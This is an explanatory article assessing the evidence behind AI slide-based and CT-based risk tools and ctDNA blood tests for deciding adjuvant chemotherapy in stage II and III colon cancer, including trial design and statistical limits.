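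The low-risk groups had different kinds of patients. The Dutch study included stage II patients only if they had a T4 tumour. QUASAR 2 also accepted T3 tumours with other high-risk features. About 120 of its 445 low-risk patients had a T3 tumour, no affected lymph nodes and more than 12 nodes examined, so they could not have entered the Dutch study. A group with so many node-negative patients should do better with or without capecitabine.

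The trial's entry rules favoured healthy patients, which could exaggerate the benefit of chemotherapy. The Dutch patients, however, had surgery in 2015 to 2019, after recruitment to QUASAR 2 had ended, and may have had better scans and better treatment for recurrences. These advantages and the selection bias that Prelaj described would make the untreated patients look better and hide part of the benefit. The published figures are not enough to work out the net effect, so the 3.5 points could be too high or too low.

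### What happened with an earlier gene test

Another bowel cancer test, Oncotype DX Colon, has already been through the kind of study needed to show who benefits from chemotherapy. The test measures the activity of twelve genes in tumour tissue and turns it into a recurrence score. Gray, Quirke and colleagues (2011) tested it on stored tissue from 1,436 stage II patients in the original QUASAR trial. Half of these patients had been randomly assigned to go without chemotherapy, so their treatment did not depend on their tumours.

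The developers of that test had prepared a recurrence score, meant to be prognostic, and a separate treatment score, based on six other genes and meant to be predictive. Among patients who had surgery alone, the cancer returned within three years in 12% of those with a low recurrence score, 18% with an intermediate score and 22% with a high score. However, patients with higher treatment scores did not gain more from chemotherapy.

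The treatment score's developers chose its genes because earlier data linked them to benefit from fluorouracil, but the link disappeared in a randomised comparison. There is less reason to expect CAPAI to predict the relative reduction in risk from chemotherapy in such a comparison, because its developers trained it only to predict deaths.

A prognostic score can still guide treatment if it separates patients widely enough. If chemotherapy lowers the rate of recurrence by a fifth in everyone, it would reduce the risk of recurrence by 2.3 percentage points in patients with a low recurrence score and 4.0 points in those with a high score. That difference is too small to change most patients' decisions. *The Essentials of Multiomics* describes the same problem with gene-based scores for bowel cancer. Their hazard ratios were between 1.5 and 2, not quite high enough for doctors to decide whether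 to offer chemotherapy, intensify it or change its length.

With the same ratio of 0.8, CAPAI's low-risk and high-risk groups would gain 1.2 and 6.4 points, a difference three times as large as with the gene score. The comparison is loose, because CAPAI's figures are for cancer deaths in mostly stage III patients, and T and N stage account for much of the separation between its groups. *The Essentials of Multiomics* concludes that pathology, improved by deep learning, has become useful enough for clinical decisions. That is reasonable as a statement about risk, but a wider separation between risk groups does not show whether chemotherapy works equally well in them.

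### What evidence would settle the question?

The quickest way to test the predictive claim would be to run the software on stored slides from trials that randomly assigned patients to chemotherapy or no chemotherapy. The original QUASAR trial is the obvious candidate because its patients' outcomes are already known and researchers have used its tissue more than once. The software would label scans of the slides without access to the outcomes, and statisticians would then estimate the effect of chemotherapy within each risk group, following a plan written beforehand.

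DoMore Diagnostics lists no finished analysis of this kind in its progress report and accepts that it still has to study historical trials to establish the test's predictive value.

A study of this kind needs many deaths. If the two risk groups are the same size and have equal numbers of deaths, the variance of the estimated difference between their treatment effects is four times the variance of the estimated overall effect. If chemotherapy had no effect in one group and a hazard ratio of 0.6 in the other, researchers would need about 480 deaths for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if most of the deaths were in one group. They would probably have to pool several trials.

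QUASAR would also leave the question mostly unanswered for stage III, because nearly all of its patients had stage II disease. Researchers can no longer randomly assign typical stage III patients to no chemotherapy, because its average benefit is well established. They could use slides from older trials that had untreated groups, if the tissue survives. Otherwise they could use trials that compared more treatment with less, such as MOSAIC, which tested adding oxaliplatin, and the IDEA trials, which tested shorter treatment. Those comparisons would show whether low-risk patients can safely have less treatment, which is closer to the choice most stage III patients face today.

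The Utrecht group's planned comparison with treated patients is a weaker substitute, but it will fill all four cells of the table with patients from one country. Koopman, Vink and colleagues (2025), whose study shares two senior researchers with the Dutch CAPAI study, made a similar comparison with another marker. Using data from 851 stage III patients in two Dutch collections, they matched treated and untreated patients on features such as tumour location and T and N stage, and compared the benefit of chemotherapy across four molecular subtypes.

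Matching can remove differences that the registry recorded, but unlike randomisation, it can't remove the effect of unrecorded reasons why one patient accepted chemotherapy and another refused. The untreated cohort also had only about 65 cancer deaths in three years, so adding a treated cohort of the same size would bring the total to perhaps 120. With that many deaths, researchers could reliably detect an interaction only if the hazard ratios in the two risk groups differed by a factor of nearly three. A finding of "no significant interaction" would therefore be weak evidence that chemotherapy works equally well in both groups. The more useful result will be the survival of treated low-risk patients, with its confidence interval, compared with the 93.7%.

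A new trial could randomly assign only low-risk patients, half to chemotherapy and half to follow-up alone. Doctors could justify this more easily than a trial in all of stage III because low-risk patients are expected to lose little by skipping chemotherapy, but such a small expected loss also means the trial would have to be very large. To show that leaving out chemotherapy lowers three-year survival by no more than 2 percentage points, researchers would need about 4,400 low-risk patients if the true loss is zero, and they would have to test more than 9,000 people to find them. If the true loss were 1.2 points, as in the calculation with a ratio of 0.8, the trial would need more than 27,000 low-risk patients, over twice as many as took part in IDEA.

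A trial with a looser limit or an earlier endpoint, such as recurrence, would be more practical, but its result could still be hard to interpret. One trial reduced chemotherapy for stage III patients whose blood showed no tumour DNA. Springer Medicine reports that the trial failed to demonstrate non-inferiority, although recurrence-free survival among patients at low clinical risk differed by only about two percentage points between the treatment groups.

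### How good must survival be without chemotherapy?

Better evidence would make the estimate of the gain more precise, but patients and doctors would still have to decide how small the gain must be to justify forgoing chemotherapy. CAPAI's 90% cut-off for the low-risk group involves a judgement about treatment, because when the risk of death is low, the gain from chemotherapy is roughly the risk multiplied by (1 − h).

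A patient might accept chemotherapy only if it lowered her risk by at least 2 percentage points. If h is 0.8, she would accept it when her risk without treatment is above 2/0.2, or 10%, which matches the developers' cut-off. That threshold falls to just under 6% if h is 0.65, and to about 4.5% if h is 0.55, the value for oxaliplatin-based treatment. The Dutch low-risk group had a risk of 6.3%, so at that risk she would refuse chemotherapy if h is 0.8 but accept it at either of the lower values.

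The harms shift the balance towards refusing. *Multiview deep-learning-enabled histopathology for prognostic and therapeutic stratification*, a study of another AI tool, gives a death rate from adjuvant chemotherapy of 0.5 to 1% and severe side effects in about 20% of patients. On those figures, treating 81 low-risk patients to prevent one cancer death would cause severe side effects in about 16 of them, and there would be roughly an even chance that one would die of the treatment. Cancer-specific survival leaves out such deaths, so a gain of 1.2 points would shrink to between 0.2 and 0.7. (With the ratio of 0.65 this correction would count them twice, because the trial behind it included deaths from every cause.)

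Guidelines already advise against routine chemotherapy in stage II, although QUASAR found that it raised five-year survival by 3.6 percentage points. If doctors consider that gain too small to justify treating everyone, it would be inconsistent to insist on chemotherapy for a stage III patient who stands to gain 2 or 3 points. The comparison is imperfect because the stage III figure covers only three years and depends on an assumption about the drug's effect. But stage matters to this decision only because it helps predict a patient's risk and response to treatment, so a reliable low-risk result should count for as much as a low stage.

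Patients also weigh the benefits of chemotherapy against its toxicity differently. In ESMO's 2017 news item *Debate on Duration of Colon Cancer Adjuvant Chemotherapy Takes Centre Stage*, the oncologist Alberto Sobrero said most of his patients preferred three months of chemotherapy to six, accepting a very small loss of effectiveness for much less toxicity, but occasionally one would not give up even 1%. No single survival cut-off can suit both groups. A report that gave the estimated risk with its margin of error, and the likely range of benefit from chemotherapy, would be more useful to them than the words "low risk".

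### Does stronger chemotherapy help high-risk patients?

Bakker and colleagues suggest that doctors could use CAPAI to intensify treatment in high-risk patients as well as to avoid it in low-risk ones. In theory, high-risk patients have the most to gain from better treatment, because their calculated three-year cancer-specific survival is only about 76% even with oxaliplatin-based chemotherapy. But they would benefit only if a stronger treatment worked, and the trial evidence is discouraging.

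ESMO's *Too much too late in high-risk, stage III colon cancer?*, published in October 2026, reports that intensified chemotherapy did not improve outcomes in high-risk colon cancer. The result probably comes from IROCAS, a French-led trial that compared FOLFOX with FOLFIRINOX, which adds irinotecan, a drug that blocks an enzyme cancer cells need to copy their DNA. In *Dr Sinicrope on CRC Abstracts to Watch at the 2026 ESMO Congress*, Sinicrope (2026) had picked out the trial before the meeting and asked whether any benefit would be worth the extra toxicity.

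IROCAS selected patients by stage, taking those with either a T4 tumour and N1 disease or any tumour with N2 disease, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *IRinotecan and Oxaliplatin for Colon Cancer in Adjuvant Setting (IROCAS)*. Its main aim, according to the EU Clinical Trials Register, was to compare three-year disease-free survival, the share of patients alive without a recurrence. CAPAI's high-risk group overlaps with these patients but also depends on the slide label, so the overall result could hide a benefit confined to tumours with a poor label. Running the software on the trial's slides would be a good way to check for one. Until someone does, a high CAPAI risk is not a reason to add irinotecan.

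Choosing patients by a different marker of high risk has not worked either. CancerNetwork's *ctDNA-Informed Treatment Doesn’t Impact RFS in Stage III Colon Cancer* reports that in the DYNAMIC-III trial, stronger chemotherapy of the same kind did not reduce recurrences in stage III patients who still had tumour DNA in their blood after surgery, a sign of very high risk. This fits marker B, where the patients labelled high-risk are those whom the treatment fails. This pattern may be why ESMO's article describes sorting patients by the molecular features of their tumours as more promising, since those features could point to different drugs.

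A longer course is the other way to intensify treatment, and the evidence for it is mixed. In high-risk stage III disease, six months of oxaliplatin-based chemotherapy has been associated with fewer recurrences than three. But the final results of SCOT, one of the IDEA trials, showed no significant overall survival advantage for six months in these patients. The investigators, quoted by CancerNetwork, stressed the extra nerve damage and hospital visits. Franken also found that survival was no worse with the shorter course among Dutch patients, including those with high-risk stage III cancer. A high CAPAI risk might be a reason to choose six months for someone who tolerates the drugs well, but no trial has tested this use.

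For now, a high-risk result is most useful to patients who might otherwise go without standard chemotherapy. Of the 82 high-risk patients in the Dutch cohort, about 32 died of their cancer within three years. If fluoropyrimidine treatment has a hazard ratio of 0.65 in such patients, it would have prevented nine or ten of those deaths, and adding oxaliplatin would have prevented about three more. A patient inclined to refuse chemotherapy may decide differently on learning that the expected gain is 12 to 15 percentage points instead of 2 or 3.

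## How do other AI tools for the same decision compare?

In February 2026, Reitsam and colleagues wrote that doctors still had no perfect biomarker for deciding which stage II patients should have chemotherapy. Since mid-2025, researchers have published at least four other AI tools for that decision. Three use tissue slides and the fourth uses CT scans. Like CAPAI, all four estimate risk, not the benefit of treatment.

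### SÉMIL and the tumour's growing edge

Researchers at La Trobe University in Australia developed SÉMIL to automatically classify the pattern at a bowel tumour's invasive front, the edge where it grows into surrounding tissue. Some tumours push into the tissue with a smooth border, while others infiltrate it in strands and small clusters. The pattern helps to predict the outcome, but pathologists find it difficult to classify consistently, according to the university's *AI tool helps predict bowel cancer relapse risk*.

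SÉMIL uses vision-language models, which are trained on images paired with text and can measure how well a patch of tissue matches a written description. Like DoMore-v1-CRC, it combines the patches by multiple instance learning, but it gives some patches more weight than others. The descriptions steer it towards a feature that pathologists already know, whereas DoMore-v1-CRC learned only from patients' outcomes.

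*AI-Assisted Risk Stratification in Stage II Colorectal Cancer* (Magisson, He and colleagues, 2026) used 1,608 slides from three Australian cohorts. Its abstract gives p-values but no confidence intervals, so the intervals in brackets here are approximations derived from the p-values. The hazard ratio between the higher-risk and lower-risk groups was 4.73 (1.9 to 12) in the Austin cohort, which was used for development, 2.84 (1.4 to 5.7) in the MCO cohort and 2.10 (1.0 to 4.3) in patients from the DYNAMIC trial. The effect in DYNAMIC could therefore be very small. After adjustment for T stage, mismatch repair and the number of lymph nodes examined, the hazard ratio for all 1,220 stage II patients was 1.98 (1.2 to 3.2).

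The written descriptions seem to have helped only a little. In the external cohorts, SÉMIL had an AUC of 0.713 to 0.821, compared with 0.686 to 0.803 for similar software without them. (The AUC is the chance that the software scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The pathologist's opinion still mattered, because patients were at highest risk when the software and the pathologist both classed the tumour as infiltrative, and at intermediate risk when their classifications differed. SÉMIL may therefore work best as a second reader.

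SÉMIL's most useful result is in stage II patients whom US guidelines already class as high-risk, since doctors are most likely to offer them chemotherapy. It separated these patients into higher- and lower-risk groups in all three cohorts, with hazard ratios of 2.96 to 3.50. But the abstract doesn't give the lower-risk group's survival, which a patient would need to know before declining treatment. It also reports no test of chemotherapy benefit. DYNAMIC randomised patients to a blood-test-guided decision or usual care, but it did not randomise the chemotherapy itself.

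SÉMIL may pick up information that Histotype Px misses, because DoMore-v1-CRC discards image tiles that cross the tumour's outline. Nobody appears to have tested whether the two work better together.

### HistoNav, which also uses the stage

HistoNav, from the British company Oxford Cancer Biomarkers, is meant for stage II and IIIA cancer. Xu, Fotheringham and colleagues (2026), in *HistoNav*, first trained a network to describe tissue using unlabelled image tiles, without data on patient outcomes. The software then links neighbouring tiles into a map that preserves the tumour's layout, which DoMore-v1-CRC does not use. Two further networks use this map to estimate the risk of cancer death and to identify patients with a good prognosis.

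The paper describes HistoNav as working entirely on routine slides, but its second step also uses the patient's age and sex, the tumour's location, and the T and N stages. HistoNav's hazard ratio should therefore be compared with CAPAI's rather than with that of the slide label alone. Xu and colleagues say that the risk group still predicted survival after adjustment for stage, but their table of adjusted results doesn't include a hazard ratio for the risk group.

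They trained the software on patients from QUASAR 2, the trial used to validate CAPAI, and kept back 225 of them for testing. They also tested it on 233 patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour data, and 413 from SCOT, the trial that compared three and six months of chemotherapy.

| Test cohort | Patients | Labelled high-risk | Hazard ratio for cancer death, high against low risk |
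|---|---|---|---|
| QUASAR 2, held back | 225 | 34 | 6.03 (2.73–13.33) |
| TCGA | 233 | 23 | 5.46 (1.89–15.78) |
| SCOT | 413 | 22 | 2.35 (0.83–6.61) |
| All three | 871 | 79 | 4.61 (2.78–7.66) |

The SCOT result matters most because SCOT is the only cohort whose figures match the stages HistoNav is meant for. Stage IIIA means that the tumour has not grown through the muscle layer (T1 or T2) but has reached a few lymph nodes. Xu and colleagues list 709 QUASAR 2 patients as stage IIIA, but only 98 patients there have a recorded T1 or T2 tumour, so most of the 709 must have had more advanced stage III disease. TCGA has the same problem, with 88 patients listed as IIIA and nine T1 or T2 tumours. In SCOT, 146 patients are listed as IIIA and 146 have T1 or T2 tumours, but the hazard ratio was the lowest of the cohorts and not statistically significant. With only 22 high-risk patients, this is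 weak evidence that the software fails in its intended group, but it is not good evidence that it works either. The researchers also excluded 258 of the 671 SCOT patients because their follow-up on cancer deaths was missing or incomplete.

The company's main claim is that HistoNav can safely identify patients who don't need chemotherapy. The paper says that 96.1% of those labelled low-risk will not die of their cancer, but in its results table that figure applies to everyone outside the high-risk group, and the figure for the low-risk group is 94.6%. Both are high mainly because few patients died. The low-risk figures imply 68 cancer deaths among the 871 patients, so a doctor who called everyone low-risk would have been right 92.2% of the time. (The high-risk figures imply only 46 deaths among the same patients, so the two sets can't both include every cancer death.) The estimated five-year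 survival of the low-risk group, 93.2% (90.7–95.0), is a better guide.

Xu and colleagues did not test whether chemotherapy helped. QUASAR 2 and SCOT had no untreated group, and treatment in TCGA was not randomised. A low-risk label from HistoNav therefore gives little information about survival without chemotherapy. The researchers advise against choosing treatment based on an intermediate or high result alone, because only 19% of the patients labelled high-risk died of their cancer.

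### SurvFinder and the immune cells around the tumour

A team led from Sun Yat-sen University Cancer Center in Guangzhou used a different approach for SurvFinder, the multiview model for stage II. They first trained a network to predict relapse and looked at which parts of the slides it relied on most. In patients who stayed well, many of these areas contained tertiary lymphoid structures, clusters of immune cells that resemble small lymph nodes. A second network finds these clusters and grades their maturity, and a third estimates the risk of relapse from their appearance, size and distance from the tumour.

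This makes SurvFinder easier to explain than DoMore-v1-CRC. Clusters between 1 and 4.5 mm from the tumour's edge were especially informative, and mature ones were more common in patients who did not relapse. *Multiview deep-learning-enabled histopathology for prognostic and therapeutic stratification* argues that a lack of interpretability held back CAPAI's clinical adoption. That may be part of the reason, but the lack of prospective evidence is at least as important, and SurvFinder has none either.

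The researchers used 6,950 slides from 1,604 patients. The AUC for relapse was 0.827 (0.789–0.864) at the hospital where they trained the software and 0.805 at each of two other Chinese hospitals, with intervals from about 0.75 to 0.86. In TCGA it fell to 0.712 (0.621–0.804). One likely reason is that the Chinese patients each had at least three usable slides, while many TCGA patients had fewer. The software was more accurate when it had more slides, so a laboratory that scans only one slide per patient might get worse results.

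SurvFinder's best-known figure is a hazard ratio of 8.23 (5.43–12.47) for relapse, after adjustment for other risk factors. It comes from the training hospital, although each patient's score came from a version of the software trained on other patients. The researchers also used the relapses in each cohort to choose that cohort's cut-off. A hospital can't do this for new patients, because it doesn't yet know who will relapse. More reassuringly, the groups still differed significantly when the researchers applied one fixed cut-off to every cohort.

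Of the four tools, SurvFinder has the most direct evidence on chemotherapy. At all three Chinese hospitals, high-risk patients who had chemotherapy relapsed less often than those who did not. Among low-risk patients, there was no significant difference.

This pattern would appear even if chemotherapy worked equally well in both groups. For example, it might lower the relapse rate by 40% in everyone, with 60 relapses in the high-risk group and 15 in the low-risk group. If similar numbers of treated and untreated patients relapsed, the expected p-value would be about 0.05 in the high-risk group and 0.3 in the low-risk group, so only high-risk patients would appear to benefit.

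The researchers therefore also ran the correct test, for an interaction between risk group and treatment. They found no interaction at the training hospital, and a significant or nearly significant one at the other two. These results are encouraging but inconsistent. Doctors and patients chose the treatment, so other differences between treated and untreated patients could have produced the results. The researchers call the analysis exploratory.

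Studies of some other slide models have reported implausibly large benefits from chemotherapy. *Artificial intelligence in the surgical management for colorectal cancer*, a 2026 review, cites a model by Xiao and colleagues in which chemotherapy had a hazard ratio of 0.15 among high-risk stage II patients. That would mean 85% fewer events, whereas the pooled stage II trials found about a fifth fewer deaths. Differences between the treated and untreated patients probably explain much of the apparent benefit.

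### IRIS-CRC, which starts with a CT scan

IRIS-CRC uses the CT scan that patients have before surgery. A neural network analyses the scan from several angles and labels the patient low, uncertain or high risk. For patients labelled uncertain, a score based on the pathology report then determines the risk. The score depends on whether the tumour is T4, how many lymph nodes were examined, and whether the cancer has invaded nerves, blood vessels or lymph vessels. Each patient ends up in one of four groups, from favourable to very poor.

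Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced risk stratification for stage II colorectal cancer*, studied 2,992 patients from 12 centres. They used 1,110 patients for training and 477 for internal validation, according to ESMO Daily Reporter's *AI-driven tool shows to improve risk stratification in colorectal cancer* (2025). They used the other 1,405, from eight separate centres, for external validation, which is the largest of the four tools' external validations.

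Three-year disease-free survival was at least 95% in the favourable group and at most 55% in the very poor group, with the other two groups in between. The abstract gives neither a hazard ratio nor confidence intervals, so the precision of these figures is unclear.

In the external cohort, IRIS-CRC placed 27.1% of the patients that a guideline-based system rated high-risk in its favourable group. It could help these patients most, because their doctors would usually consider chemotherapy. It also placed 6.5% of the guideline's low-risk patients in its very poor group. If that is right, about one in 15 patients who would normally have only follow-up has close to an even chance of recurrence or death within three years. Judging this claim requires knowing how many patients it is based on.

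Huang and colleagues report that the tool performed well both in patients who had chemotherapy and in those who didn't. Like DoMore Diagnostics' similar argument for Histotype Px, this doesn't show who benefits from chemotherapy, because treatment was not randomised and the abstract reports no comparison of treated and untreated patients within each risk group. IRIS-CRC is interesting mainly because a CT scan could contain information that a thin slice of tumour does not, so adding a CT result might improve a slide-based test.

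### OncoProg, whose results may change treatment

The software did not influence patients' care in any of these four studies, but an older tool, OncoProg, did in a British study. OncoProg uses a tumour slide to measure whether the cell nuclei contain an abnormal amount of DNA and how much of the tumour is connective tissue. According to Xu and colleagues' summary of earlier research, five-year cancer-specific survival among about 1,000 stage II patients was 90%, 83% and 73% in OncoProg's low-risk, intermediate-risk and high-risk groups, respectively.

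Oxford Cancer Biomarkers (2025) announced the first patient in January 2025 and said the test helps to identify people who are more likely to benefit from chemotherapy. As with Histotype Px, that goes beyond evidence about survival. The study took place at four hospitals in the West Midlands and enrolled 93 patients, according to ISRCTN's *Assessment of the impact on chemotherapy decision-making and cost effectiveness* (2024), its entry in a public registry of trials. The patients had stage II disease or stage III disease with a T1 to T3 tumour and N1 nodes. The decision runs as follows:

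1. The oncologist receives the OncoProg result with the standard test results, and writes down which treatment the standard information alone would support.
2. The oncologist then records whether the OncoProg result changes that recommendation.
3. At the appointment, doctor and patient first agree on a treatment using the standard information.
4. They discuss the OncoProg result, and the oncologist records any change they agree on.
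5. Both fill in a questionnaire about using the test.

Recording each treatment plan twice shows how much the OncoProg result changes decisions. But under the procedure in the ISRCTN entry, the oncologist can already know the result when writing the first plan, which records what the standard information supports, so the result may influence that plan too. The small number of patients also limits precision. If treatment changed for 20 of the 93 patients, the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 31%.

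A larger limitation is that the study has one group and no planned follow-up after the decision. It can show whether doctors and patients act on the test and find it acceptable, but not whether acting on it was the right decision. If a low-risk patient skips chemotherapy and the cancer returns two years later, the study will not record the recurrence. The study finished in May 2026, and its registry entry, last updated in June, had no results.

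Even so, OncoProg is ahead of CAPAI in one respect, because the Utrecht group is still preparing its intervention study. That study would be more informative if it followed patients for several years.

### Why the hazard ratios cannot be ranked

CAPAI's hazard ratio of 10.71 seems to beat SurvFinder's 8.23 and HistoNav's 4.61. But a hazard ratio depends heavily on where the developers draw the lines between groups. Suppose that a risk score follows a bell curve and that the rate of cancer death doubles with each standard deviation. The same score, in the same patients, then gives very different ratios:

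| Groups compared | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Upper half against lower half | 3.1 |
| Top 9% against bottom 80%, as with HistoNav | 4.1 |
| Top 27% against bottom 41%, as with CAPAI in QUASAR 2 | 4.5 |
| Top tenth against bottom tenth | 11.5 |

The mix of patients also affects the comparison. CAPAI covers stages II and III, so its high-risk group can consist largely of patients with many affected lymph nodes. SÉMIL, SurvFinder and IRIS-CRC cover only stage II, so they must separate patients who are more alike. SurvFinder's ratio is for relapse, while CAPAI's is for cancer death. Adjusted ratios, such as SurvFinder's 8.23, also aren't directly comparable with unadjusted ones.

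The ratio for a single tool also varies widely between cohorts. HistoNav's fell from 6.03 to 2.35, and SÉMIL's from 4.73 to 2.10. These drops are as large as many of the differences between tools.

None of these studies compares its tool with CAPAI on the same patients. Xu and colleagues write that HistoNav outperforms gene-based tests on hazard ratios, but acknowledge that they took the other tests' figures from the literature. They say they could not run the rival tools because the trained models were not available. The Oslo developers had declined to release theirs for commercial reasons.

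David Kerr of the University of Oxford is an author of both the HistoNav paper and the 2022 CAPAI study by Kleppe and colleagues, and a principal investigator of the OncoProg study, so a lack of contact between the groups is probably not the obstacle. The 225 QUASAR 2 patients whom HistoNav was not trained on would be an easy place to start, although too few of them died to settle much. SCOT would be better, because neither tool was trained on its patients. Researchers could have each tool label the same share of SCOT patients low-risk, then count the cancer deaths in each low-risk group.

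Until someone makes such a comparison, CAPAI's main advantages are that it covers all of stage III and that researchers have tested it in a nationwide group of patients who had no chemotherapy. Researchers have gone further in testing SurvFinder for benefit from chemotherapy, though only in stage II and without randomisation. The table gives results from outside each tool's development data where they are available.

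| Tool | Patients covered | Validation | Main result | Evidence of chemotherapy benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPAI | Stages II and III | 1,075 treated trial patients; 453 untreated Dutch patients | Hazard ratios for cancer death 10.71 (6.39–17.93) and 7.9 (4.1–15.2) | None yet; non-randomised comparison planned |
| SÉMIL | Stage II | Two Australian cohorts with 911 slides | Hazard ratios 2.84 and 2.10 | None reported |
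| HistoNav | Stages II and IIIA, by its developers' description | 233 TCGA and 413 SCOT patients | Hazard ratios for cancer death 5.46 (1.89–15.78) and 2.35 (0.83–6.61) | None |
| SurvFinder | Stage II | 683 patients at two Chinese hospitals; 178 TCGA patients | AUC for relapse 0.805 at both hospitals, 0.712 in TCGA | Non-randomised, with inconsistent interaction tests |
| IRIS-CRC | Stage II | 1,405 patients at eight centres | Three-year disease-free survival from at least 95% to at most 55% | None reported |
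| OncoProg | Stage II and some stage III | About 1,000 stage II patients in three cohorts | Five-year cancer-specific survival 90%, 83% and 73% | None; 93-patient study of treatment decisions, no results posted by June 2026 |

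## How does the test compare and combine with a blood test for tumour DNA?

Histotype Px estimates risk from the removed tumour, while a blood test for circulating tumour DNA (ctDNA) looks for cancer still in the body. Dying cancer cells release fragments of their DNA into the blood, where half of it disappears within roughly 35 to 139 minutes. Tumour DNA found weeks after surgery therefore probably comes from cells the operation left behind.

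A positive blood test is a much stronger warning than a high-risk slide result. Loeffler, Bando and colleagues compared the two in 1,404 Japanese patients in *HIBRID* (2025), using their own AI slide model. Patients with ctDNA had a recurrence or died at 10.3 times the rate of those without it. Patients the slide model classed as high-risk did so at 2.3 times the rate of those it classed as low-risk. But only 17% of the patients had ctDNA, and the blood test did not separate the other 83% by risk.

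### How laboratories find tumour DNA

The most sensitive tests are "tumour-informed", which means that the laboratory first learns what to look for. Signatera, the commercial test used in the Japanese cohort, works as follows:

1. The laboratory sequences DNA from the stored tumour tissue and finds mutations that the patient's healthy cells lack.
2. It chooses up to 16 of them and builds a test for that patient.
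3. After surgery, it extracts loose DNA from a blood sample. Nearly all of this DNA comes from healthy cells.
4. It copies and sequences the relevant stretches. The result is positive if at least two of the chosen mutations are present.

Other tests look for changes common to many cancers, without using tumour tissue. They are simpler to organise but less sensitive. *Circulating tumor DNA in gastrointestinal cancers*, a critical review by Mukherjee, Sarfraz and colleagues (2026), reports that with repeated testing, tumour-informed tests found 88% of recurrences and the others found 59%.

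The number of mutations tracked matters because so little of the DNA comes from the tumour. Suppose a sample contains 5,000 copies of the genome and one copy in 10,000 is from cancer cells, which is close to the limit of the best tests. A laboratory that tracks two mutations can expect one mutant fragment in the sample, with a 37% chance (e⁻¹) that there are none. Tracking 16 mutations raises the expected number to eight and lowers the chance of none to below 0.1%.

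The blood test result also takes time. For some weeks after an operation, injured healthy tissue releases extra DNA that can mask the tumour's. Oslo University Hospital says the first blood test is usually done at least four weeks after surgery. The laboratory then needs time to analyse the sample, and a tumour-informed test also requires sequencing the tumour. The slide result can be ready within days.

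### Why a negative result does not rule out cancer

Mukherjee and colleagues report that up to half of the patients whose cancer returns initially test negative for tumour DNA. Some small deposits release too little DNA to detect, and detection also depends on where the cancer returns. *Added value of tumor–stroma ratio to postsurgery circulating tumor DNA* (Franken, Heilijgers and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which blood tests after surgery missed 60 to 80% of later recurrences in the lungs and the peritoneum, the lining of the abdomen.

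Blood tests for tumour DNA (ctDNA) are improving quickly, so a trial's conclusions about an older test may not hold for a newer one. In figures from the company behind the Oncodetect test, a single sample after surgery detected 72.2% of recurrences within two years when the laboratory sequenced the tumour's whole genome, compared with 42.2% for the older version, which covers only the protein-coding part, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *WGS Oncodetect showed higher recurrence sensitivity than WES Oncodetect in colorectal cancer* (2026). Even the newer version missed more than a quarter of the recurrences.

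### DYNAMIC: less chemotherapy in stage II

DYNAMIC was the first of three important trials in which the blood result determined treatment. It randomly assigned 455 stage II patients, 302 to a decision based on ctDNA and 153 to one based on the usual risk factors. Blood was tested four and seven weeks after surgery, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Patients with a positive result had fluoropyrimidine chemotherapy, with or without oxaliplatin, and those with negative results had no chemotherapy.

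The blood test cut the share of patients on chemotherapy from 28% to 15%, and recurrence-free survival at two years was not worse by more than the 8.5 percentage points the trial allowed. But chemotherapy adds only a few points in stage II, and the two groups differed in treatment for only about one patient in eight, so the trial would probably have succeeded even if the blood test had picked patients at random.

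DYNAMIC shows that doctors can follow such a strategy without disastrous results. It doesn't show that ctDNA-positive patients benefit from chemotherapy, because all of those in the ctDNA-guided group were meant to receive it. They also received stronger treatment. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that 9.5% of patients in the ctDNA-guided group received oxaliplatin, compared with 2.7% of those managed without the blood test, but there was no evidence of better outcomes.

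### DYNAMIC-III: a harder test in stage III

Chemotherapy is standard in stage III, so using a negative blood test to justify reducing it requires stronger evidence. The DYNAMIC-III investigators tested patients five to six weeks after surgery and asked their doctors which treatment they would normally give. They randomly assigned half the patients to that treatment and half to treatment adjusted to the blood result. The ASCO Post's *Postsurgical ctDNA Testing in Stage III Colon Cancer for Treatment De-escalation* reports on 968 patients, of whom 702 had no detectable ctDNA.

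For ctDNA-negative patients, the adjustment meant lighter treatment, such as three months of combination chemotherapy instead of six, or a fluoropyrimidine without oxaliplatin. The share who had oxaliplatin fell from 88.6% to 34.8%, and hospital admissions caused by treatment fell from 13.2% to 8.5%. Three-year recurrence-free survival was 85.3% with lighter treatment and 88.1% with standard treatment. The result did not meet the trial's limit, so the investigators could not conclude that lighter treatment was as good. Given the size of the groups, the true difference could be from about eight percentage points worse to two points better with lighter treatment.

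Patients at low clinical risk did well either way, with three-year recurrence-free survival of 91.0% on lighter treatment and 93.2% on standard treatment (Danen, 2025). A slide test might help with such patients, because doctors already needed the tumour's stage to interpret a negative blood test. But most patients in the lighter group still had some chemotherapy, so the result is weak evidence about omitting it altogether.

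Three-year recurrence-free survival was 49% in ctDNA-positive patients, compared with 87% in the rest. Stronger chemotherapy did not help the ctDNA-positive patients. At two years, 51% of those who received it were free of recurrence, compared with 61% of those on standard treatment.

### CIRCULATE: 21 patients against 15

CIRCULATE, which Folprecht and colleagues presented in May 2026, is the first randomised trial of whether ctDNA-positive patients benefit from chemotherapy. It enrolled stage II patients in Germany and Austria whose tumours had intact mismatch repair. The investigators planned to randomise 231 ctDNA-positive patients but found only 41 among 1,396 participants (2.9%) before the funding ran out. They assigned 26 to chemotherapy and 15 to observation, and did not tell the observation group their blood results.

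| Comparison | Patients (chemotherapy, observation) | Three-year recurrence | Hazard ratio for recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone as assigned | 26, 15 | 36% and 62% | 0.48 (0.17–1.33) |
| Per protocol, leaving out untreated patients in the chemotherapy group | 21, 15 | 19% and 62% | 0.23 (0.06–0.87) |

The first row is the fair comparison, and the difference it shows could be due to chance. The trial's main outcome, disease-free survival, was also not significantly better (61% versus 38%, hazard ratio 0.55, confidence interval 0.21 to 1.48).

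Most of the enthusiasm comes from the second row, which compares roughly four recurrences with nine. Of the five people assigned to chemotherapy who never started it, three withdrew their consent and two had metastases found on scans after the positive result, according to CancerNetwork's *Chemo Guided by ctDNA Improves Outcomes in Stage II MSS Colon Cancer* (2026). Leaving out those two removes patients with an especially poor outlook from the chemotherapy group. Nobody looked for similar patients in the observation group, so any there stayed in the comparison. The observation group also had more high-risk tumours, with four of 15 patients having a T4 tumour or an emergency operation, compared with one of 26 in the chemotherapy group.

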